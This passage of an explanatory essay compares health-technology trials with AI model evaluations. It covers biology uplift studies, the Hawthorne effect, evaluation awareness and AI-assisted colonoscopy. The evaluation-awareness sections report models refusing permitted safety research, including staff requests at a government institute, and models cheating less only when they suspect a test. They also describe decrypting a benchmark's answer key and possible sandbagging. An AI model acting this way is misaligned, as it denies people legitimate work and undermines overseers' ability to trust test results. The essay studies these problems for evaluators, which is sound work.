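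Papoutsi and colleagues conclude that each site may need time to adapt such a service before researchers test it in a trial. This would bring the trial closer to routine use, since clinics change the services they adopt. It would also make the result harder to interpret, because each of the seven sites would be testing a somewhat different service.

Patients adapt too. *A theory-based analysis of the implementation of online asynchronous telemedicine platforms* describes a platform on which many patients had to play down their symptoms because otherwise it told them to call an ambulance. The platform's designers might not have foreseen this, and they would not have seen it if they tested the platform on accurate descriptions of symptoms. The review also reports that many companies offered their platforms at little or no cost during the pandemic, and that some practices did not plan to continue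 afterwards. A low introductory price can act like a research grant, supporting a service only while it lasts.

### What a model's score leaves out

The same problem arises when a person uses a language model. Suppose a model identifies the right treatment for 90% of users when it has all the relevant facts. If 70% of users supply those facts, and 80% of those who get the right answer follow it, about 50% will get the right treatment (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). A model that was right 99% of the time would raise this only to 55%. If every user of the original model supplied the facts, it would rise to 72%.

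This example assumes that the steps are independent and that users contribute nothing. In practice, some users would have found the right treatment anyway, so the model's benefit is only the improvement over what users would achieve without it. A user who knows the subject can also notice a mistake and ask again, so that user and the model together may do better than either would alone. A beginner using the model may do worse than the model would by itself.

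Evidence from hospitals also suggests that the user matters. In the hospital system that Unell and colleagues studied, a user's job and department helped predict whether they would reject an answer. In the last 19 weeks of the study, staff rejected about 39% of the few answers they rated. Unell and colleagues also cite research that found few clinics had made machine learning tools part of routine care, despite hundreds of regulatory approvals worldwide.

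A randomised human uplift study puts the user back into the test, and so can measure how much a model helps people.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study. Language models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so the researchers worried that the models could help untrained people acquire dangerous laboratory skills. But the written tests could not show whether a beginner with a model could do the physical work.

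The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks, which ranged from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

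The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. The table compares the result with what people had expected.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Everyone had expected the models to more than double the success rate. In the trial, five people completed the core tasks without a model and four completed them with one. The difference was not statistically significant.

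The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The main result is compatible with both a large harm and a large benefit, so it does not show that the models gave no help.

Other results suggest that the models gave some help. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, that group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them.

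With all the tasks combined, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range about 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. It still suggests a modest benefit and makes the large benefit the forecasters expected less likely.

Strong written scores seem to have led to so little partly because words are a poor way to teach a manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like, which a learner may not get from written advice. Two-fifths of the people with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, so the models could not comment on what it looked like.

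The models also often gave wrong details when a task required an exact choice of materials, and beginners would have struggled to notice these errors. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have spotted the errors, which may be why other studies have found larger benefits for trained scientists. Experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language that beginners don't use.

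In the cell-growing task, participants who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed than those who used them lightly. This comparison was not randomised, and people who were stuck may have asked more questions, so it doesn't show whether better use would have helped. People with models came to think less of them between the second and eighth weeks, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

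The trial gave its participants help that few beginners would have elsewhere. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to set one up or buy materials, which could be a major obstacle in real life. They received hourly pay, a bonus for finishing and four hours of training in how to use language models. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some requests. But the trial took away other help that a determined person could find. Participants could not ask an experienced friend, post a question on a forum or study at home.

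The trial therefore does not directly show how likely a beginner would be to succeed outside it. It is better evidence of how much mid-2025 models added when everything else was the same. Even that amount could change with the setting, since a model might help more with the planning and purchasing that the trial left out.

### The same comparison at a keyboard

Novices gained much more when they could do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on several written and programming tests of biology. After statistical adjustment, the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one programming task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The two groups did about equally well only on a test that required long written answers.

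The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which makes a correct answer about three and a half times as likely. Novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong, though the tests were hard enough that they often came close to human experts or beat them.

On many of these tests, novices with a model also did about as well as the model did alone, or better, so including a person does not always reduce the score. It may matter more whether the person has to do something the model can't do for them. A user can often copy an answer that is text or code, but in a laboratory they have to turn the answer into careful movements and recognise when something has gone wrong.

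The contrast between the two studies is suggestive, but they used different tasks and participants. Nobody randomly assigned the same beginners to a written and a physical version of one task, which would better measure the gap between knowing how to do a task and being able to do it.

Both studies were published in February 2026, and AI models have become much more capable since the laboratory work ended in August 2025. Even during the eight weeks, participants gained access to two newer models, one only four days before the end. More capable models probably make fewer of the factual mistakes that sent beginners after the wrong materials. They may also be better at asking for missing information, which would leave users with less to do. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors, and suggest that augmented reality could help teach manual skills by adding instructions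 to what a person sees.

Using the 5.2% as an estimate for current models would therefore be a mistake. Some causes of the low figure will probably last longer than others. Better models can remove factual errors fairly quickly, but beginners will still need to practise the manual work unless a machine does it.

### Agents and the tools people build around them

The comparison with telehealth is strongest where a person has to act on what the technology produces. A nurse has to read the alert, a GP has to change the prescription, and a beginner has to carry out the AI model's advice. A test of the technology alone measures only the first step, and the later steps can fail however well the technology performs.

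The argument that tests mislead by including help that is missing in use is weaker for AI agents that complete a task on their own. If an agent can find a fault in a program, repair it and check the repair, no user has to understand the answer or put it into practice. A benchmark that gives the agent a complete task, with the same tools and permissions it will have at work, leaves out much less of what happens in use. Such an agent is more like a drug than like telehealth, because a drug doesn't depend on a busy clinic to take effect once the patient has swallowed it.

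Even so, agents seldom remove the need for people altogether. Someone still has to describe the task, give the agent access to the right files and decide whether to accept the result. In the software study by Demirer and colleagues, the amount of code grew faster than the number of finished releases, apparently because people still had to review the code. A company that gives agents more to do may move the unmeasured work from the people who used to do the task to the people who check it.

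A system can also do better in use than it did in its test. Developers have limited time to test a model before release, but users can spend months building tools around it. They may connect it to a database, have a second model check its work, or write instructions for a particular job. For example, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a task requiring ten correct steps about 35% of the time. If a user adds a program that catches and corrects half of the errors, each step will succeed 95% of the time and the whole task about 60% of the time, with no change to the model.

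Health services can also improve after a trial. Managers in the Whole System Demonstrator expected to improve their service once the trial's rules allowed changes, and Henderson and colleagues showed how much cheaper it could become. But a clinic has to make such changes with its own staff and budget, whereas a programmer who builds a better tool around a language model can share it online, and thousands of people may be using it within days.

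A test can overstate how well a system will perform in use if the help it had in the test is missing, and understate it if users have better tools than the testers did. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system should ask who did the supporting work in the test, and whether its own staff will have time to do the same. An official worried about misuse should ask what a skilled group could build around the model that the testers did not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because they gave beginners ordinary chatbots and did not test what happens when people add better tools.

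## People and models that behave differently when observed

A test can mislead even when it covers the right people and gives them no extra help, because people who know they are being studied may change what they do. Health researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. AI developers have a similar problem with models that can tell when they are being tested.

### The Hawthorne effect

The Hawthorne effect is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where engineers in the 1920s changed the lighting to see how it affected workers' output. For decades, textbooks reported that output rose whether the lights became brighter or dimmer, because the workers responded to the attention. The economists Steven Levitt and John List tracked down the original data and reported in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011) that it did not fit this story. The engineers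 had changed the lights on Sundays, and output rose the next day, but it also rose on Mondays when nobody had changed the lights. Levitt and List found at most weak signs of a subtler response to the experiments.

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies, eight of them randomised trials, designed to measure whether taking part in research changes people's behaviour. Most found some effect, but the studies differed so much in method and setting, and were so open to bias, that the reviewers could not say how large the effect usually is or when to expect it. The reviewers also thought researchers needed new concepts, since filling in a questionnaire and working in front of an observer may affect people for different reasons.

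Many hospitals send auditors to watch whether staff clean their hands. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system* (Srigley et al., 2014) reports data from a Canadian hospital where dispensers recorded each use automatically, whether or not an auditor was nearby. Staff used hallway dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight, and the increase began only after the auditor arrived. Staff may have known about the electronic system, but it ran all the time, so it cannot explain the difference.

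As with the burden of trial paperwork, comparing two groups cancels out this distortion only if it affects both equally. Suppose that, when nobody is watching, a poster raises hand washing from 40% to 60% of the occasions that call for it. With an auditor present, staff might wash on 85% of occasions without the poster and 90% with it. A trial that relied on auditors would find a gain of 5 percentage points, but the gain in routine use would be 20. Observation can also exaggerate a benefit, for example if staff follow a tedious new procedure only while a researcher is there. Something similar may have happened with the English GPs who used the back pain tool out of commitment to the study.

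### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

AI models can notice tests too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces the first report of this to Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. During a retrieval task, the model remarked that someone might have inserted part of the text as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is in a test. A model that recognises a test may or may not say so, and either way it may or may not act differently as a result.

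Researchers can measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test. With access to the model's internals, they can instead use a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the answer from the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. They count how often a model mentions a test by searching its replies and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

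Changes in behaviour are harder to measure, because researchers need to know what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test. They can compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real use, or tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. They can also alter its internal activity, which they call *steering*.

A simple formula shows why both recognition and behaviour matter. If suspicion of a test is the only relevant difference between the test and real use, then:

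failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (share of tests the model suspects − share of real tasks it suspects) × (failure rate without suspicion − failure rate with suspicion)

Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 10% of the rest. If it classifies 90% of tests and 20% of real tasks as tests, it will delete files without permission in 1.9% of tests and 8.2% of real tasks. An older version with the same two deletion rates that recognised only 30% of tests would do so in 7.3% of tests. The developer would see unauthorised deletions in testing fall by about three-quarters from the older version to the new one. If both versions classified the same share of real tasks as tests, the new one would be no safer in use.

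Spotting tests creates no gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. It also creates no gap if the model suspects real tasks of being tests just as often. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to check a test's result, but does not prove it wrong.

### How well models recognise tests

Li and colleagues published EvalDetectBench in September 2026 to provide a standard measure of how well models recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as public chats and coding sessions that programmers had shared. Twelve models each read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange was part of a benchmark. A transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

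The researchers measured each judge's performance by AUROC, as Wong and colleagues did for the sepsis model. Here, AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one. The 12 judges had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5.

The newest model in each closed-source family was best at spotting tests. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89 between Anthropic's oldest and newest models, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. Anthropic's oldest model in the comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also its smallest, so size may explain some of that rise. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Developers have since released much stronger models, which will be better at spotting tests if the trend has continued.

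Some of this success could come from the choice of transcripts. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest were longer sessions in which an agent used tools. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would get an AUROC of about 0.60 on that basis alone. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may differ from the private conversations that make up most use.

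Li and colleagues found another bias in earlier methods. They had six models judge transcripts of the same six models in real use. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none, because all the transcripts came from real use. The bias seems to come mainly from the models' writing style rather than from what users asked for. It remained when the researchers had another model rewrite the last few messages.

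This bias can change which model appears most aware. The best remedy is to compare a model's tests with real conversations from the same model family, but an unreleased model has no real conversations of its own. For such cases, Li and colleagues offer a statistical correction, which they describe as a practical fix with unknown error.

The wording of a question can matter even more. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain benchmark tasks in software and office work, it almost never said that they were tests, but it nearly always did when asked where the same transcripts came from. Both answers make sense, since a benchmark can contain a task that someone would want done. But a researcher who asked only one of the questions would have reached a very different conclusion about the model depending on which one it was.

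Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also don't measure how often a model thinks about tests without being asked.

### Real coding work as a comparison

For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had an unusually good source of examples of real use. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

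The researchers wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage research into AI safety. Another model played the user and made up the results of any commands the tested model ran. An existing tool for this kind of simulation often produced implausible results, so they rebuilt it to imitate Claude Code closely.

A model might recognise such a test because the simulation is poor or because the task itself is strange. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues took tasks that institute staff had given Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. They then showed three Claude models a real session beside a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and the other two did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

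The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and often cited the high stakes as the reason. A better simulation would not solve this, because few people currently ask a model to do such sensitive work. If companies later give models real tasks of this kind, the models may suspect that those are tests too. The test could then still predict their behaviour, because they would suspect real tasks about as often as simulated ones.

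Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. The evidence would be stronger if the scenarios had been harder to recognise as tests, because a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with research they found objectionable. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, though only twice, when institute staff asked for help with their own research. One of these requests was to format descriptions of the scenarios for this study. The refusals were therefore not just a reaction to the simulation.

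### Suspicion that models do not express

The same study shows that how often a model mentions being tested is not a reliable measure of how well it can recognise a test. When reasoning before answering, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the sabotage scenarios from real work. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect one.

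The testing method also affects these counts. When a model said it suspected a test, the simulating model could go back to an earlier point and try again. A count based only on the final attempt will therefore miss suspicions voiced in earlier attempts.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared signs of test awareness inside six open models with signs in their answers. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the task as a test or as real use. For each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the model's best internal layer. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test.

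The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were not reliably the ones where a model mentioned a test. The correlation between probe scores and mentions stayed below 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement, and for most of the models a random internal signal correlated about as well. This may be partly because the models rarely mentioned tests. The probe could also be detecting differences in topic, style and length between benchmark questions and real prompts, rather than recognition of tests. The carefully matched pairs make this less likely but don't rule it out.

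Developers have begun to look for unspoken awareness of being tested in their own models. Anthropic reported measurements of it in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, internal signals suggested the model had considered the possibility of a test without saying so.

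The summary also breaks the result down by turn, meaning each step in a conversation. The awareness was only internal in 6.5% of turns, only expressed in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear. If we exclude the unclear turns, someone who read only the model's text would have found about one in seven of the turns with awareness.

More recent figures are higher, though they measure different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. A judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, using readings of the tested model's internal activity. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it chose to do. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the news site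 Forkast reports Apollo's figure.

| Model | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Transcripts where awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Samples with signs of awareness, at high reasoning effort | 41.1% |

Awareness seems to be increasing, judging by the Claude figures, but the Astra figure comes from different tests and shouldn't be ranked against them. As cheema points out, we can't tell from the 43% whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A model that suspects a test might add a polite warning to its answer or abandon a plan to break the rules, and both could count as a choice that awareness shaped.

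### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic directly tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when observed in 2025. Researchers looked for internal features (patterns of activity associated with particular concepts) that had grown stronger while they trained the model to behave well. Several concerned fake, suspicious or fictional content. When they suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model spoke less about tests and misbehaved more.

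Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on its suspecting that it was being tested. But a feature that responds to suspicious content might also make a model careful about a real fraud, so suppressing it could remove ordinary caution too. Steering can also damage a model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, it made several models talk more about tests, but at high strength one of them gave empty answers at some settings. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which steering changed safety-related behaviour, so the result for Sonnet 4.5 is not isolated.

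A simpler experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

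The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but it comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts on an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws. It may have learned to avoid cheating only when a task looks like a trap. If so, its results on such tasks would be a poor guide to how honestly it behaves in ordinary use.

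In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. Contrary to the usual worry, all six models they tested made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable real use, so the evaluations understated how safe the models were.

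The proposed explanation for the gaps is that the models often misjudged what an evaluation was for. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose substantially improved its results, while giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent might see a notice that a folder is off limits, assume the test is about finishing a task despite obstacles, and open the folder, when in real work it would have stopped to ask.

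This also suggests another reading of the Fable 5.2 experiment. The added line told the model that it was in a test and hinted that the test was about how agents behave. The hint may have affected its behaviour more than knowing it was in a test. Repeating the experiment with a line that mentions a benchmark but not its purpose would help to separate the two effects.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort tests of ability as well as tests of behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model that was supposed to find obscure facts on the web worked out that the question came from the BrowseComp benchmark, then found and decrypted the benchmark's answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model could find a fact for a user, because a user's question has no answer key. A model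 could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to look less capable.

The effect of recognising a test on behaviour seems to vary a good deal between models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, mentioned tests much more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but found only modest effects on its behaviour. In the same month, the company described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always spoken.

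Some testers have responded by saying less about their results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests designed to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail and other crimes. The model recognised the tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another model for a similar reason. In September 2026, OpenAI told readers of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to weigh the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

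### How far the comparison with people holds

A nurse may wash their hands more carefully in front of an auditor, and a model may cheat less in a benchmark than in routine use. In both cases, evaluators record good behaviour under observation and have to guess how the nurse or model behaves otherwise. The size of their error depends on how much observation changes behaviour, which they cannot determine from observed behaviour alone.

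The effect of being observed probably fades more in people than in models. Staff may make a special effort when a trial begins, but over the months they get tired, grow used to the researchers and have other work to do, so a long trial may come closer to ordinary behaviour than a short one. If training has given a model a habit of behaving well whenever it suspects a test, it will still have that habit after 10,000 tests, unless someone retrains it. A longer benchmark will therefore produce a more precise score without removing the error this habit causes.

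The direction of the error is also harder to guess with models. A nurse being audited knows what the auditor wants to see and will usually try to do it. Models may behave better when they suspect a test, as Fable 5.2 seems to have done, or worse, as in OpenAI's study. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system therefore can't just assume the safety results are too good and discount them.

Most AI tests also lack a comparison group, so even if being observed had the same effect on every task, that effect would remain in the score. Comparing two models on the same test removes it only if both recognise the test equally often and react in the same way. The EvalDetectBench results make this doubtful when one model is newer than the other.

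AI testers have some advantages over researchers who run health trials. Patients must normally agree to take part in a trial, so researchers can seldom hide it from them, whereas AI testers can try to make a test look like ordinary work. This worked in the AISI study as long as the tasks were ordinary too, which is one reason to replay real conversations with a new model. Testers can also run the same task thousands of times and change only one sentence, but a hospital can't make a nurse repeat the same shift with and without an auditor.

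Researchers can also look inside the model. A nurse asked whether the auditor made a difference may not know or may not want to say, but a probe doesn't rely on self-report. Steering can show how the model behaves when its suspicion of being tested is weakened. These methods matter more if models stop writing their suspicions down, which OpenAI warns could happen during training. For now, they can supplement evidence from real use but can't replace it. The Canadian hospital learned how much its auditors changed behaviour because the dispensers kept counting after the auditors left.

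## What appears only with time and scale

Even a test that perfectly imitated ordinary use would end after a certain number of patients or conversations, and some problems appear only later. Staff may return to their old routine once the researchers have gone, and a failure too rare for the test to catch may appear once millions of people use the product.

### How long health programmes last

Researchers use "sustainment" and "sustainability" to mean the continuation of a programme after its trial or initial funding ends. Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues (2012), in *The sustainability of new programs and innovations*, reviewed 125 studies of sustainability, nearly all in medicine, public health and mental health. About 65% of the studies did not define what they were measuring, and nearly half used self-reports.

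The share of clinics that sustain a programme can vary greatly with how we define "sustain". Suppose 100 clinics took up home blood pressure monitoring during a trial. Three years later, 80 still lend out the monitors, 50 still have a nurse who checks the readings, and in 20 the patients' blood pressure is still as low as it was in the trial.

Stirman and colleagues propose a fairly strict definition of sustainment. After the initial support ends, the core elements must continue at a level that can produce the intended health benefits, and the organisation must still have the capacity to deliver those elements. Researchers also have to decide how long to wait before assessing it. *Barriers and facilitators influencing the sustainment of health behaviour interventions*, a review of programmes in schools and childcare, included only studies that collected data at least six months after outside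 support had stopped. *The sustainability of health interventions implemented in Africa*, a 2025 review, found a clear definition for only 55% of the interventions it covered.

In the studies that Stirman and colleagues reviewed, programmes more often survived in part than in full. Where independent observers judged the quality of the work, fewer than half of the health workers kept it at a high level. But only 19 of the 56 studies that tracked how much of a programme people carried out after the support ended found a decrease. Another 17 found an increase, 3 found no change, and 17 found that some parts grew and others shrank.

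*An initial typology of approaches used by policy and practice agencies* reports that only 23% of programmes lasted at least two years, citing a review of 125 studies, apparently the one by Stirman and colleagues. They warned that the results were too varied to support a general rate, so the 23% is a poor forecast for any particular programme. The typology paper also cites a review of 18 health programmes in schools, none of which kept all its components after outside support ended. That is a demanding standard, since dropping one minor activity would be enough to fail it.

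Ending a programme can also be the right decision, for example when a better treatment becomes available, and a programme that continues may not be a good one. Stirman and colleagues found 66 studies that examined what influenced whether programmes lasted. Only nine identified the programme's effectiveness as an influence, while 22 identified the workforce, such as whether there were enough staff. Researchers may not have asked about effectiveness, but the result fits the history of telehealth, in which services spread or stalled for reasons that had little to do with trial results.

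### AI polyp detection in trials and in ordinary clinics

Continued use of a technology can also change the people who use it. The clearest example so far comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Since the late 2010s, companies have sold AI software that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination.

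In an analysis of 20 randomised trials, the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, according to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). But *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that the improvement is clearest for very small polyps, and that nobody has yet followed patients long enough to learn whether fewer die of cancer. The review also reports a 39% increase in removals of hyperplastic polyps, which adds cost and worry without preventing cancer.

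Results from ordinary clinics have been weaker. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that many observational studies found no benefit. They were replying to letters about their work, including one with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). Observational studies can mislead if the patients examined with AI differ from the others, so these results do not prove that the trials were wrong, but they are a reason to doubt that clinics will get the full 8.1 points.

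Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period of AI use. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

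| Phase | Less experienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI was removed | 36.3% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, less experienced doctors did significantly better with AI, but experienced doctors did not. A hospital with mostly senior staff might therefore gain little. But the measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, where the software seems to help most, so it could understate the benefit.

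### Unaided detection after regular use

Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors perform without AI once they regularly work with it. Four Polish clinics had introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors who used AI on some days performed colonoscopies without it on others. The researchers compared these colonoscopies without AI with those from the three months before the software arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

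The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After its introduction, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points had a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

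On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3%. Someone who compared only AI days with non-AI days would conclude that the software raised detection by about 3 points, from 22.4%. But detection with AI was about 3 points lower than before the software arrived. Chance could explain either difference. If the drop in unaided detection is real, though, many of the earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit, because the same doctors often treat both groups and randomly assigning patients cannot correct for a change in the doctors.

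There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the study was not randomised, that it covered two short periods in one country, and that the drop could reflect seasonal changes or a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues point out that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

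The drop also varied between clinics. It was 12.1 points at the clinic with the highest starting rate, though this may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to conclude much from. There is no sign in these figures that the growths the doctors missed were the most serious ones, but the study was too small to rule this out.

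Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may simply have paid less attention, having grown used to a machine that pointed things out. People with decades of practice seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that when software takes over the search, doctors shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They argue that this is dangerous only if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the software fails or is switched off. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate checks on performance with and without it.

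The Norwegian study found no such drop. After the software was removed, both groups of doctors performed about as well as before, after adjustment for differences between patients. This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The study's measure also counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it would not detect a decline if doctors who lose concentration mostly miss tiny ones.

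AI might even teach beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures once they worked independently. With so few doctors, the difference could easily come from the individuals rather than their training. A commentary on another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that study's results reassuring.

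Budzyń and colleagues describe their finding as a hypothesis and call for better trials. A good trial would randomly assign doctors, rather than patients, to work with or without AI for a year, then measure how well both groups perform without it. Until someone runs such a trial, the Polish study is a reason for hospitals to keep checking how well doctors perform without AI, but it isn't strong evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

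### Why an AI test result can expire

In all these studies, the software stayed much the same while the doctors and patients changed. With a general-purpose AI product, the software often changes too. A drug that passed its trial in 2015 is the same molecule today, but a developer may replace the model in an AI product without changing the product's name, sometimes within weeks.

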